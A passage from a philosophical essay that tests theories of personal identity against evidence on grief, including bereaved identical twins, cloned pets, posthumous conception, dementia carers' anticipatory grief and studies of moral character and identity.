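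The argument is probably strongest in a more modest form. If people in many situations treated the loss of the mind as the loss of the person, and still did so when we questioned them carefully, the psychological view would explain their behaviour well. But their behaviour would be better evidence of what they value in one another than of the psychological view. What they value in one another also isn't quite the same as what matters in survival, because Kate's reasons for missing Anna may differ from Anna's reasons for wanting to live.

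### What is mourned, how much, and what would help

Studies of grief can fail to distinguish what people mourn, how intensely they mourn it, and what would console them. A questionnaire that adds up answers about yearning, anger and sleepless nights measures intensity. Kate might get the same score after the crash as after Anna's move to Argentina, though she would be mourning different things.

Two people can also grieve the same person with different intensity. Nussbaum says that she and her sister loved their mother equally, but their mother was part of her sister's daily life, while Nussbaum lived far away. Her sister had many more expectations to undo, and Nussbaum thinks this explains why their grief faded at different rates. So if one group of mourners scores higher on grief than another, they may have lost someone they valued more, or someone who was a larger part of their daily lives.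 This will matter in the studies of bereaved twins, because twins have often shared much of their lives as well as their genes.

Grief can also fade while the loss stays the same. Eight years after her mother's death, Nussbaum still believed that her mother was dead and that she had been wonderful. The main change was in tense, from a mother who is a central part of her life to one who was. A researcher who saw only a falling grief score might conclude that something had made up for the loss.

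We have to be equally careful about consolation, because comforting someone is different from restoring what they lost. Ruth's visits may comfort Kate, and so may a dog or a good night's sleep, but Kate won't think any of them has given her mother back. The childless women in the survey were often asked why they didn't just adopt. One replied that people said it as if it were a trip to the supermarket. Even if adoption had made her happy, the children she had imagined would still never have existed. To find out what would undo a loss, we have to ask directly and not infer it from how much better someone feels.

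### What each view leads us to expect

Suppose, for the sake of a test, that people mourn someone as gone when, and only when, she really has stopped existing. The views then lead to different expectations about Kate:

| If Anna is | When Kate should mourn her as gone | What would give Kate her mother back |
|---|---|---|
| A genome | Not while Ruth lives | Ruth is already enough |
| A living organism | When the body dies, with earlier grief over her condition | Only the same organism, alive and well |
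| An embodied mind | When her brain can never again produce consciousness | Only the same brain, working again |
| A chain of mental links, with any reliable cause | When too few links remain, perhaps late in dementia | A good enough copy |
| A life lived among other people | When that life ends, possibly long after her mind has gone | Only the same life, taken up again |
| A soul | When the soul leaves, whenever that is | Only the same soul |

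Each row needs all three measurements. For example, even on this assumption, fierce grief at the bedside counts against animalism only if Kate says her mother is no longer there.

Ratcliffe's account complicates these tests because it leads us to expect much the same pattern whatever a person is. When someone's mind fails, most of the possibilities she shared with others are lost too, so grief over those possibilities will look like grief over the mind. To separate them, researchers would need to compare two groups: people who have lost a future with someone whose mind is intact, such as an estranged parent, and people whose relative has lost her mind but never had much part in their plans. If Kate said the same things about a mother in Argentina as about a mother in a vegetative state, her grief would depend on the relationship and the plans, and we could learn very little from it about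 what Anna is.

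## Does it console that the genes survive? Twins, clones and children

Suppose Anna dies and her identical twin, Ruth, survives. If Anna were her genome, nobody should mourn her as gone, least of all Ruth, whose own body still carries that genome. Hardly any philosopher thinks a person is her genome, but people offer something like this view as comfort when they tell a mourner that her mother "lives on in you." We can see whether the comfort works by looking at what happens when an identical twin dies.

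Fraternal twins, unlike identical ones, come from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together. If the survival of a genome made up for a death, people who lose an identical twin should grieve less than people who lose a fraternal twin.

### What surviving twins report

Identical twins seem to grieve more than fraternal twins when their twin dies. The psychologist Nancy Segal has collected questionnaires from bereaved twins since the 1980s. An early study, *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives* (Segal and Bouchard, 1993), compared 49 surviving identical twins with 19 fraternal ones. The identical twins rated their grief higher on average. The twins also rated their grief for their twin above their grief for a mother, father or grandparent.

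*Psychobiological and Evolutionary Perspectives on Coping and Health Characteristics Following Loss* (Segal and Blozis, 2002) uses data from 397 people who were at least 15 when their twin died. They rated their grief from 1 (no grief) to 7 ("total devastation; suicide point"). One group of 245 rated how they had felt in the first month or two after the death. Identical twins averaged 5.93 and fraternal twins 5.47. A separate group of 152 rated their current grief, on average about six years after the death. Identical twins averaged 4.73, still above the middle of the scale, and fraternal twins averaged 3.90.

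Reed, Segal and Miller (2021) analysed a larger sample of 423 survivors. Identical twins again reported more grief, just after the death and at the time of the survey. An earlier paper had also found that their grief faded more slowly, but in this sample that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These are averages, and Segal says in *Twin Loss* that the two kinds of twin overlap a good deal, with some fraternal twins just as devastated as identical twins. The studies are also not independent, since many of the same people appear in more than one.

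The bigger difficulty is that identical twins also tend to be closer friends than fraternal twins. Segal and Blozis asked the survivors how close they had been to their twin, on a scale from much less close than casual friends to much closer than any best friend. They estimated how much the grief of identical and fraternal twins would differ if they had been equally close. For grief just after the death, the gap shrank from about 0.5 points to 0.3 and was no longer statistically significant. For current grief, it shrank from about 1.0 to 0.8 and remained significant.

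The remaining 0.8 may not be due to shared genes. One question, answered after a death, is a crude measure of a lifelong friendship, and any closeness it misses will still show up as a difference between identical and fraternal twins. The group describing current grief also included only 30 fraternal twins. When the same people ticked off physical symptoms such as poor sleep and loss of appetite, the two kinds of twin hardly differed, averaging 6.6 and 6.4 out of 20.

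About half of the volunteers came through support groups for people who have lost a twin. People who coped well with the death are unlikely to join one, so the scores probably overstate how much most surviving twins grieve. Some volunteers were also recalling a month several decades earlier. Identical twins outnumbered fraternal twins by four to one, and Segal and Blozis suspect that the fraternal twins who took part were unusually grief-stricken. If so, the true difference in grief between identical and fraternal twins is larger than the one they found.

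### What the Swedish registers add

Studies based on official records don't depend on volunteers. Song, Larsson and colleagues (2020), in *Risk of psychiatric disorders among the surviving twins after a co-twin loss*, used Swedish registers to find 4,528 people who had lost a twin between 1973 and 2013. They left out anyone whose twin had died before the age of two and anyone who already had a psychiatric diagnosis. They compared the bereaved twins with 22,640 twins of the same sex and age whose twin was alive, and with 4,939 of the bereaved twins' other brothers and sisters, who had lost the same sibling. They counted first psychiatric diagnoses made in hospitals and specialist clinics.

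They report hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, one group is getting diagnoses at twice the rate of the other. Bereaved twins had a ratio of 1.65 compared with twins whose twin was alive. In the first month after the death it was 7.16, though that figure is based on 15 cases among the bereaved and 10 in the much larger comparison group. After more than ten years it was still 1.59.

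The comparison with siblings is the most useful here because everyone in it was mourning the same person. Surviving identical twins had 2.45 times the rate of their siblings, and surviving fraternal twins had 1.29 times. A fraternal twin is no more closely related to the dead twin than the other siblings are, so relatedness can't explain the extra 29%, but growing up side by side might. The twins' extra risk was greater relative to siblings further from them in age, which fits that explanation.

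Relatedness could still explain some of the difference between 1.29 and 2.45, but so could the greater closeness of identical twins, which registers don't record. Genes could also have an effect unrelated to grief. If some genes make both mental illness and early death more likely, the death of an identical twin is a sign that the survivor was already at risk. Song and colleagues tried to limit this problem by excluding people with earlier diagnoses and adjusting for family history, and they point out that shared genes wouldn't produce a sudden jump in the month after the death. A diagnosis is still an indirect measure of grief, because most people who mourn a twin never get one, and some who get one would have become ill anyway.

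In *Loss of a co-twin at birth and subsequent risk of psychiatric disorders* (2021), the same researchers, Song, Fang and colleagues, followed 787 Swedes whose twin had died within 60 days of birth. The survivors had no memories of their twin and had never made plans together, so they can't have missed them in the ordinary way. Yet their rate of psychiatric diagnoses was 1.56 times that of other twins born at the same stage of pregnancy. A genetic bond may not explain the difference, because a difficult pregnancy can harm both babies, and parents who have lost one child may bring up the other differently. Comparing the survivors with their brothers and sisters gave a similar ratio, 1.43, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

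In all these studies the mourner is also the person with the surviving genome. Kate's position is more like that of parents who lose one newborn twin and take the other home. Cuisinier and colleagues studied 142 bereaved Dutch parents in 1996, and according to *Considerations for Practice in Supporting Parental Bereavement in the Neonatal Intensive Care*, those who had lost a twin grieved no differently, early or late, from those who had lost a single baby. The parents of twins also had to grieve while becoming attached to the baby who lived. Having a living twin doesn't seem to have lessened their grief, though this is only a rough test of the genome view because some of the pairs were presumably fraternal.

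Surviving twins talk about the company they have lost. Segal went to a convention of bereaved twins in Denver in 2009, where teenagers mourned having to go through adolescence without their twin, and older people said the death still felt unreal decades later. Mary Morgan, a psychologist who had lost her twin brother at 21, spoke of extreme loneliness, which a song or a smell could bring back. Ruth would also be reminded of her loss whenever she looked in a mirror.

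### Why shared genes might mean more grief

So the genome's survival doesn't prevent severe grief, and grief is on average stronger when the mourner shares more genes with the dead person. These findings are odd if a person is her genome, because then the more of Anna's genome Ruth carries, the less is lost when Anna dies.

Evolutionary psychologists have an explanation for the extra grief. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how a gene could spread by making its carriers help their relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene. In its usual form, his rule is that such a gene tends to spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two relatives are related, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up. For identical twins *r* is 1, and for fraternal twins and other full siblings it is ½.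 If Ruth has one fewer child because she helps Anna, the rule is met when Anna has more than one extra child as a result. If they were fraternal twins, Anna would need to have more than two.

Kin selection, as biologists call this, should therefore have left us inclined to care most about our closest relatives. It explains grief less directly, because by the time Ruth is grieving she can no longer help Anna. The psychologist John Archer has suggested that grief is a by-product of attachment to other people, which was useful even though it makes us miserable when they die. Others reply that distress at being separated is useful in itself, since it makes us search for someone who may only be lost. Segal and Blozis discuss both ideas, which each explain grief through attachment.

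Nobody can perceive another person's DNA. Segal and Blozis treat relatedness as a stand-in for whatever leads relatives to recognise one another and bond, such as noticing how alike they are. They don't suppose that people have a special mechanism for mourning identical twins, who occur in only about one in 250 births.

A follower of Archer could say that growing up together entirely explains how much twins grieve for each other. Studying twins raised apart who meet as adults would help to settle this. Segal and Blozis predict that losing a newly found identical twin would hurt more than losing an adoptive sibling, but the early data they cite cover only how familiar and close such twins feel to each other while both are alive.

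If they are right, kin selection explains why Ruth became so attached to Anna, but it doesn't follow that she was attached to Anna's genes. We like sweet things because sugar kept our ancestors alive, but a child who asks for a biscuit wants something sweet, not a better chance of having descendants. Likewise, an evolutionary account of Ruth's grief explains only how strong it is, not who or what she has lost.

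### Husbands, wives and adopted children

Married couples usually share no more genes than strangers do, so a widow's grief is a good check on how much relatedness matters. Fernández-Alcántara and Zech (2017), in *One or multiple complicated grief(s)*, combined questionnaires from 1,105 people in France and Belgium who had lost someone at least six months before. The questionnaire covers 19 symptoms of severe, lasting grief, such as yearning and disbelief, and scores run from 0 to 76. The averages below are adjusted for the mourner's sex, the time since the death and whether the death was natural or traumatic.

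| Who died | Genes shared with the mourner through descent | Number of mourners | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Half, unless adopted | 70 | 38.3 |
| Husband, wife or partner | Usually none | 617 | 34.4 |
| Brother or sister | Half on average | 22 | 28.7 |
| Parent | Half | 218 | 22.4 |
| Grandparent | A quarter on average | 178 | 14.3 |

The difference between losing a child and losing a partner could be due to chance. Children and parents are equally close relatives, yet the scores for losing them were 16 points apart. In a smaller sample, *Toward a preventive approach to prolonged grief disorder in palliative care* likewise found no reliable difference between people who had lost a spouse and people who had lost a parent, though only 15 had lost a spouse.

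An evolutionary psychologist can account for all this. Children matter more than parents because they have more reproduction ahead of them. Segal found that twins grieved as much for a spouse as for a twin, which she explains by pointing out that nobody can pass on genes without a partner. This fits a widow of thirty better than a widow of seventy-five, who won't be having more children. Once the theory allows for age, health and the need for a mate, it can fit nearly any order of scores. A simpler explanation is that people grieve most for those around whom they have built their lives. *The Relationship of Grief Reactions with Cognitive Emotion Regulation Strategies* found that grief varied with how often the mourner had been in contact with the dead person, as well as with how closely they were related.

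The French and Belgian figures have weaknesses too. More than half of the participants answered internet advertisements, and they scored higher than the rest. Only 22 had lost a brother or sister. Most people expect to outlive their parents, which may account for much of the gap between parents and children.

Fernández-Alcántara and Zech did not separate adopted children from biological ones, so we can't tell from their figures whether adoptive parents grieve as much as biological parents. It is hard to believe that a couple who adopted a baby and brought her up for twenty years would grieve much less than biological parents if she died, but this should be tested.

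### A second dog

Some owners have paid for a new animal with the old one's genome. In the late 1990s the American businessman John Sperling gave researchers at Texas A&M University more than two million dollars for the Missyplicity project, an attempt to clone Missy, a mongrel who belonged to his friend Joan Hawthorne. Dogs proved difficult to clone, and the researchers' first cloned pet, in 2001, was a cat named CC. She was cloned from a calico with orange patches but had no orange fur. The gene for orange fur is on the X chromosome, and each cell of a female cat switches off one of its two X chromosomes. CC grew from a cell that had switched off the one carrying the orange version of the gene.

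Missy died in 2002, and a laboratory in South Korea produced clones of her five years later. Hawthorne told the New York Times that the clone she met was not at all like Missy, who had been calmer.

Companies now clone dogs for about $50,000. Barbra Streisand had two clones made from her dog Samantha. In 2018 she said that they had different personalities and that she was waiting to see whether they would develop Samantha's seriousness. She wrote that "you can clone the look of a dog, but you can't clone the soul", and that the clones' faces made her think of Samantha and smile. In 2025 the retired American football player Tom Brady announced that his dog Junie was a clone of Lua, who had died two years before. Brady, an investor in the company that cloned Lua, said that cloning had given his family a second chance.

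Ralph Fisher, a Texas rancher, went further. After scientists at Texas A&M cloned his famously gentle steer, Chance, he came to feel that the calf, Second Chance, was the same animal come back. The radio programme This American Life reported in 2005 that Second Chance had attacked Fisher twice and put him in hospital, and that Fisher forgave him. Fisher's story is the best support for the genome view, but he was impressed by habits, such as the calf's choosing Chance's old spot in the yard to lie down. He thought the genes had brought back the gentle character he missed.

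Philosophers such as Christopher Grau argue that even a perfect copy couldn't replace a loved individual, and a clone is far from a perfect copy, since it starts as a newborn with no memories. A clone of Anna would be less like her than Ruth is, because Ruth grew in the same womb, went to the same school and remembers 1960. Anyone who doesn't regard Ruth as Anna has even less reason to regard a cloned baby as Anna.

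### His child, or his brother's

Diane Blood's husband, Stephen, caught meningitis in 1995, and doctors took sperm from him while he was in a coma. He had not consented in writing, so British law didn't allow her to use it, but in 1997 the Court of Appeal let her take it to Belgium for treatment. She later had two sons using the sperm. In Israel, the parents of Keivan Cohen, a soldier killed in 2002, went to court for permission to use his sperm, and in 2013 a woman who had never met him gave birth to his daughter. After the attacks of October 2023, Israel made it easier for parents to have sperm taken from sons who had been killed, and well over a hundred families did so.

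These families could want a child without thinking that they would get the dead man back. The Bloods had been trying for a baby before Stephen fell ill, and Cohen's family told the court that he had wanted children. Such a birth restores part of a future that the dead man had hoped for and his family had expected to share. Ratcliffe would say that it reopens a possibility, but the father still can't be part of it.

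Suppose that a widow's husband had an identical twin, and that the clinic offered her the twin's sperm because her husband's frozen sperm had spoiled. The baby would be as closely related to her husband genetically as his own child would have been, and an ordinary paternity test couldn't tell the difference. Some widows might accept, and might be glad of the family likeness. But most would think that the baby was their brother-in-law's child and that they had lost the chance of having their husband's. If so, they care which man the child came from, and sharing his genes isn't enough.

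### A heart and a piece of bone

Abbey Conner was twenty when she died in 2017, and her heart went to a man in Louisiana named Loumonth Jack. Her father, Bill, cycled 1,400 miles from Wisconsin to meet him. Jack handed him a stethoscope. Bill told reporters afterwards that his daughter was alive inside Jack and that he had been reunited with her.

If we take him literally, he is a counterexample to the claim that people mourn only a mind, because a heart has no memories and he wept to hear it. Yet he didn't treat Jack as Abbey, and he continued his ride after the visit. It seems more likely that he had found something of hers that was still working, and a stranger who was alive because of her. He wouldn't have cycled 1,400 miles for a lock of her hair, though it would have kept her DNA just as well. An identical twin's heart wouldn't have been enough either, because he wanted to hear the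 one that had been beating when she was born.

Families want remains for some of the same reasons, even when nothing in them is alive. The attack on the World Trade Center in 2001 killed 2,753 people. By August 2025 the New York medical examiner had identified remains of 1,653 of them and was still working, often with small fragments of bone. Some relatives ask to be told each time the laboratory matches another fragment, while others ask never to be told again. Those who want to know say they want certainty and something to bury. An animalist who thinks that a dead person can still exist as a corpse might say that a family with a whole body has the person back, but nobody could say that about a piece of bone.

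The laboratory uses the genome as evidence of whose bone it is, as a court uses fingerprints. If Anna and Ruth had both died in the towers, a standard test couldn't have told their remains apart, but Kate would still have wanted to know which were her mother's.

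## Is the person already gone? Dementia, brain injury and grief before death

Kate gets no comfort from the fact that her mother's genes survive in Ruth. Many people who look after a relative with dementia grieve while the relative is still alive, even though a living body ought to be more of a comfort than surviving genes. This pre-death grief, also called anticipatory grief, is the most direct evidence that families mourn the loss of a person's mind.

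### What the grief questionnaires measure

The psychologists Samuel Marwit and Thomas Meuser published the best-known grief questionnaire for these families in 2002. Carers rate their agreement with 50 statements from 1 to 5, so totals run from 50 to 250. According to *The three dimensions of caregiver grief in dementia caregiving* (Chan, Yap and colleagues, 2019), a total above 175 counts as high grief.

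*The Greek Version of the Marwit–Meuser Caregiver Grief Inventory* (Tsigkou, Tsironi and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups of statements. Eighteen statements are about what the carer has given up, such as freedom and sleep. Fifteen are about sadness and longing for the patient, and seventeen are about worry and feeling cut off from other people.

So less than a third of the inventory is about missing the patient. Suppose Kate barely sleeps and has no friends left. She scores the maximum of 5 on each of the 35 items about sacrifice, worry and isolation, but the minimum of 1 on each of the 15 items about longing. Her total is 35 × 5 + 15 × 1 = 190, which counts as high grief. If she instead sleeps well and has plenty of company, but scores the maximum on longing for her mother and the minimum on everything else, her total is 15 × 5 + 35 × 1 = 110, well below the threshold.

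Real answers are rarely so lopsided. Chan and colleagues gave the inventory to 394 carers in Singapore, most of them sons and daughters, and the average total was 141. They used a revised grouping that puts questions about worry together with those about sadness and longing. Of the carers with totals above 175, 91% scored high on these questions and 75% scored high on sacrifice. People who miss the patient badly therefore tend to be worn out as well, and a total score can't show how much of it comes from each.

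It is uncertain how common pre-death grief is. Rodriguez Colmenares, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory grief among caregivers of people living with dementia*, give 10% to 32% of carers, while Tsigkou and colleagues give 47% to 71%. Both ranges come from earlier reviews. Rodriguez Colmenares and colleagues point out that researchers define and measure this grief differently. The percentage also depends on how they distinguish grief from ordinary sadness.

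Studies agree more about how the grief develops. Wangliu and Che (2025) reviewed 12 studies in *A systematic review of coping and pre-death grief among dementia family caregivers* and concluded that grief grows as dementia advances. Rodriguez Colmenares and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of 4,580 carers, and six of the studies linked more severe dementia to more grief. However, a study of Lewy body dementia found no link between grief and the stage of the disease. In Singapore, the most prominent problem for carers was isolation when dementia was mild, sacrifice when it was moderate, and sadness, longing and worry when it was severe.

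We should expect roughly this if Kate loses Anna bit by bit as Anna's mind fails. But severe dementia also means more lifting, washing and broken nights. Nine of the studies in the 2026 review found more grief among carers who felt more burdened. In Singapore, even the scores for sadness, longing and worry correlated at 0.68 with a separate measure of burden, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

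The scores also depend on the carer. Both reviews report less grief among people who cope through acceptance, humour or asking for help, and more among those who cope through denial. Two daughters could therefore get quite different scores for the same changes in their mother.

Two studies in the 2026 review found less grief among carers who felt closer to the patient, although we might expect people to grieve more for someone they are close to, as bereaved twins do. Perhaps a carer who still feels close to her mother has so far lost less of the relationship. Another study in the review found no link between grief and the quality of the relationship.

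### A loss without a date

The American family therapist Pauline Boss introduced the term "ambiguous loss" in the 1970s, after working with the families of soldiers missing in action. She distinguished losses like theirs, in which the person is physically absent but the family can't stop thinking of him as one of them, from losses like dementia, in which the person is physically present but seems psychologically absent. In either case there is no death certificate or funeral, and friends don't know whether to send a condolence card.

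Some researchers now use "ambiguous loss" more narrowly. In the grief-stress model, which Rodriguez Colmenares and colleagues adopt, it means changes in the relationship between carer and patient, such as less conversation or companionship. It is one of two main sources of grief in the model, along with role overload, which covers what the carer loses by providing care.

Boss's two kinds of loss may be ambiguous in different ways. The soldier is either alive or dead, and his family would know which if somebody found him. Kate could know everything about her mother's brain and still not know whether to say that her mother has gone. If Parfit is right that questions about identity sometimes have no answer, there may be nothing more for her to find out. A believer in souls would say there is an answer, and that Kate's position is more like that of the soldier's family.

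### "My Paul had gone years before"

*The journey with dementia from the perspective of bereaved family caregivers* (Peacock, Hammond-Collins and Forbes, 2014) presents accounts by seven widowed spouses and four adult children of the whole course of a relative's illness. All the patients had died in care homes within the previous year. One wife, whom the researchers call Lois, said of her husband, "He just disappeared on me," and went on, "My Paul had gone years before."

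Taken alone, these words strongly support the view that people mourn a mind. But Lois also said she had managed to do things for him that she had never thought she could, because he was "your person" and you didn't want them to be uncomfortable. She remembered seeing a tear in his eye, and took it as a moment of clarity in which he knew how much he had lost. Both remarks make sense only if someone was still there to feel discomfort and to know what he had lost.

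Lois was not necessarily confused. She may have meant that the man she could talk to and rely on had gone, but that her husband was still there and needed her. The grandchild in Urminsky and Bartels's example talks about a grandmother in the same way.

Lois wasn't unusual in continuing to care for her husband. According to Peacock and colleagues, relatives often go on giving care after the patient moves into a home, and their depression and anxiety don't always ease. One carer they interviewed said that signing the papers for the home had been "my hardest day". The patient's mind presumably changed little that day, so a further loss of mind can't explain why the day was so hard. Guilt or coming back to an empty house might explain it.

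When Kate warms her hands before touching her mother, or asks a nurse to turn the radio down because her mother hates the noise, it suggests she thinks someone is there whose afternoon can go well or badly. Nobody does these things at a grave. Her visits alone are weaker evidence, because people visit graves too, and she may go to the nursing home out of duty or because she would be ashamed not to.

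Many families also grieve again when the patient dies. Peacock and colleagues cite research in which the death came as a shock to relatives who had spent years watching the person decline. They also cite work that found severe or complicated grief (grief that stays intense and unresolved) among some bereaved spouses. Tsigkou and colleagues put the rate of complicated grief among carers after the death at around 20%.

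But other findings suggest that much of the grieving happens before the death. Chan and colleagues cite research in which carers grieved more before the death than after it. In a Spanish study that Peacock and colleagues describe, over 65% of bereaved carers developed no significant depressive symptoms in three years. This may be because the loss was gradual and nearly complete by the time of the funeral, but it could also be because carers were relieved that exhausting work had ended.

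Peacock and colleagues report that carers who were more depressed before the death tended to grieve more after it. This might only mean that some people are more prone to both, but it gives no support to the idea that families have a fixed amount of grieving to do and that some do it early. If that were so, those who suffered most beforehand should suffer least afterwards.

These findings in dementia are consistent with the mind-based claim, because most patients still have some mental life when they die. Anna can still enjoy a song, so Kate still has something of her to lose. It would be harder to reconcile the claim with a second grief in a family who were certain the patient's mental life had ended long before.

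### When nobody may be there

Terri Schiavo's heart stopped in Florida on 25 February 1990, and lack of oxygen left her in a vegetative state. Her husband, Michael, eventually asked the courts to let doctors remove her feeding tube, and her parents fought him for years. She died on 31 March 2005, after the tube was removed. Her husband chose a gravestone that gives the 1990 date as the day she "departed this Earth" and the 2005 date as the day she was "at peace".

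The parents disputed the diagnosis and believed that their daughter responded to them, so they weren't defending the animalist view that someone can survive without any mental life. The husband wasn't simply a psychological theorist either. The gravestone dates her departure to the cardiac arrest, but it also records the date of her later death, which evidently mattered to him even though he believed that she had already left.

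In 2014 Stephen Holland, Celia Kitzinger and Jenny Kitzinger drew on interviews with patients' relatives to argue that someone in a permanent vegetative state is neither straightforwardly alive nor simply dead. Some of the relatives thought it would be right to let the patient die, but many were concerned or horrified at the thought of doctors withdrawing food and fluids. They may have been troubled because they weren't sure the person had gone, which would be reasonable given how often doctors misdiagnose the condition. Or they may have felt that a person's body deserves gentleness even after she has gone, as most of us feel about a corpse.

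Anna's case removes the doubt by stipulation, but real families have to live with it. A daughter who still hopes her mother will wake up hasn't fully lost her, whatever has happened in her mother's brain. If she grieves again when the body dies, that may be because her hope has ended too.

### Which changes make someone seem gone

Dementia can damage memory, language, judgement and character, and not always in the same order, so researchers have tried to find out which of these losses makes a person seem already gone.

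Strohminger and Nichols first used invented cases in *The essential moral self* (2014), including the original version of the story about Jim's brain surgery. In that study, 148 people rated their agreement that he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. In a second study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait. On average, they thought a pill affecting a moral trait would change someone by 61%, compared with 39% for a pill affecting memory.

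The following year, in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied real patients by surveying 248 people who knew someone with one of three diseases. Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people tactless, cold or dishonest while leaving much of their memory intact at first. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys the control of movement. Three-quarters of the respondents were describing a husband, wife or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

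These were their average answers:

| Question | Scale | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Do you still know who the patient is? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? | 1 (not at all) to 4 (all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
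| How deep are the changes? | 0 (superficial) to 100 (fundamental) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily functioning? | 1 to 5, higher meaning more | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

A man with ALS may be unable to dress or feed himself, but his wife will usually say that he is still the same person. The wife of a man with frontotemporal dementia is less sure, even if he can do more for himself. The last row shows that the diseases were about equally disabling, so severity does not explain this difference.

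To find out which symptoms did explain it, Strohminger and Nichols asked the respondents how much each patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and on 15 traits with little connection to morality, such as curiosity and humour. The respondents also rated the patient's memory loss, language problems, difficulty with movement and depression. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each kind of change was associated with the four answers about identity, holding the other changes constant.

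Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73. Suppose two wives give the same answers, except that one reports more moral change in her husband, by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average). The model predicts that she will also report more change in who he is, by 0.73 of a standard deviation. The coefficient for language problems was 0.15, about a fifth as large. For memory loss it was −0.03, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Changes in traits less related to morality had no measurable effect either.

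All the measures together, including how long the patient had been ill, accounted for 65% of the variance in how much patients' identities seemed to have changed. That is a lot for a survey, but it doesn't mean that the measures caused 65% of the change.

Respondents who reported more moral change in the patient also reported a worse relationship with the patient. In the model, how much the patient seemed like a different person accounted for this link. Respondents were surveyed only once, so the study can't show which change came first. Strohminger and Nichols tested the reverse order, and it fitted the data less well. But a wife whose husband has become cruel may stop loving him, and then find it easier to say that he isn't the man she married. Each respondent also supplied all the ratings for a patient, so anger or exhaustion could have affected answers both about the patient's honesty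 and about whether the patient still seemed the same person.

When Strohminger and Nichols looked at the Alzheimer's patients alone, memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28, about half that of moral change. With only 114 patients, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance, but this doesn't show that memory is unimportant to their families.

"Moral" is also a broad category here. In a separate analysis of frontotemporal dementia, Strohminger and Nichols used four symptoms in place of the traits: antisocial behaviour, reduced empathy, loss of inhibition and apathy. Apathy isn't obviously a moral failing, but all four symptoms affect how the patient treats other people. A wife will notice if her husband no longer cares whether she has had a bad day.

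The respondents came from online support groups, so they may have been struggling more than most families. Even so, relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia did not, on average, say that the person had gone. When asked whether the patient was the same person underneath, they gave an average answer of 2.99, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

### What to make of beliefs, memories and hopes

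The phrase "beliefs, memories and hopes" leaves out moral character, which these relatives seem to have noticed most. If they are typical, Kate may well feel that Anna is still herself as long as she is gentle with the nurses, even if she has forgotten that she taught chemistry. Kate would be more likely to say that her mother had gone if Anna kept all her memories but mocked the other residents and felt nothing when they cried.

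This finding is awkward for Locke but less so for his successors. Parfit preferred losing his memory to acquiring an obnoxious character. A psychological theorist can accept the finding by giving some connections more weight than others, as Kate evidently does.

In these studies, losing hopes mattered no more than losing memories. Jim's loss of his desires had the same effect as the loss of his memories, and reduced motivation made no measurable difference in frontotemporal dementia. But neither study tested a hope that two people share. If Anna no longer cares whether her grandson finishes school, Kate may miss that shared hope more than any of her mother's private wishes.

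Some beliefs seem to matter much more to identity than others. In *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) asked people to imagine a pill that changed one thing about them or about someone else. The pill could change a widely shared moral belief (such as whether murder is wrong), a disputed moral belief (such as whether abortion is wrong), the content of a memory, or a preference such as a favourite colour. In the second study, with 266 people, participants judged that the person would change by an average of 49% for widely shared moral beliefs, 41% for disputed ones, 40% for memories and 33% for preferences. The first study, with 103 people, found much the same order, but the difference between widely shared moral beliefs and memories could have been due to chance.

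People thought that giving up a widely shared moral belief would change them more than giving up a disputed one, even though disputed beliefs do more to set one person apart from another. In a third study, Heiphetz and colleagues found that much of this difference arose because people expected losing a widely shared belief to do more damage to their relationships. How important the belief was to them didn't explain the difference once the researchers accounted for its effect on relationships.

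The comparison with memory was not quite fair. A pill that slightly changes your saddest memory is much milder than Alzheimer's disease, but someone who comes to think that murder is fine has become frightening. The study also did not cover ordinary factual beliefs, such as Anna's belief that Kate is her daughter. Losing that belief could damage their relationship more than a change in Anna's view of abortion would.

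Another reason not to treat character as what makes Anna a particular person is that plenty of other old women are gentle, and Kate would not accept one of them in her mother's place. Gentleness may make Anna seem like herself without determining who she is. Her memories pick her out far better, because nobody else remembers giving birth to Kate.

### Changed, or replaced by somebody else

In 2018, the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom made a similar objection to the whole line of research, arguing that these studies measure how similar someone is to her earlier self, not whether she is numerically the same person. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, give the example of Jim, who may seem like a different person if he loses his conscience, though nobody thinks he needs a new passport or no longer owes what he borrowed.

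The main reply came from De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*. Suppose Bob changes from a kind man into a man who kicks dogs, or the other way round. Both changes make him equally unlike his earlier self, yet people respond as they did to Phineas and more readily call him the same person when he has become kind. De Freitas and colleagues explain this by a common belief that everyone has a true self, deep down, and that this self is good. People therefore think Bob has found himself when he becomes kind and is no longer there when he becomes cruel.

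De Freitas and colleagues also take literally what the families of brain-damaged patients say. They think that relatives who said Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" meant that the man they loved had gone and left something like a shell. On this view, his legal identity, including his passport and birthday, can continue without him.

Starmans and Bloom answered in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*. They accept that people often believe in a good true self, and that this belief explains why becoming cruel seems a greater change than becoming kind. But they argue that Bob could lose his kindness and still exist, even if it was the most important thing about him. When people say "I'm not myself today", nobody thinks that someone else is speaking. They also ask readers to think of any good person, real or fictional, who turned bad, and to consider whether that person vanished and someone else took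 over the body.

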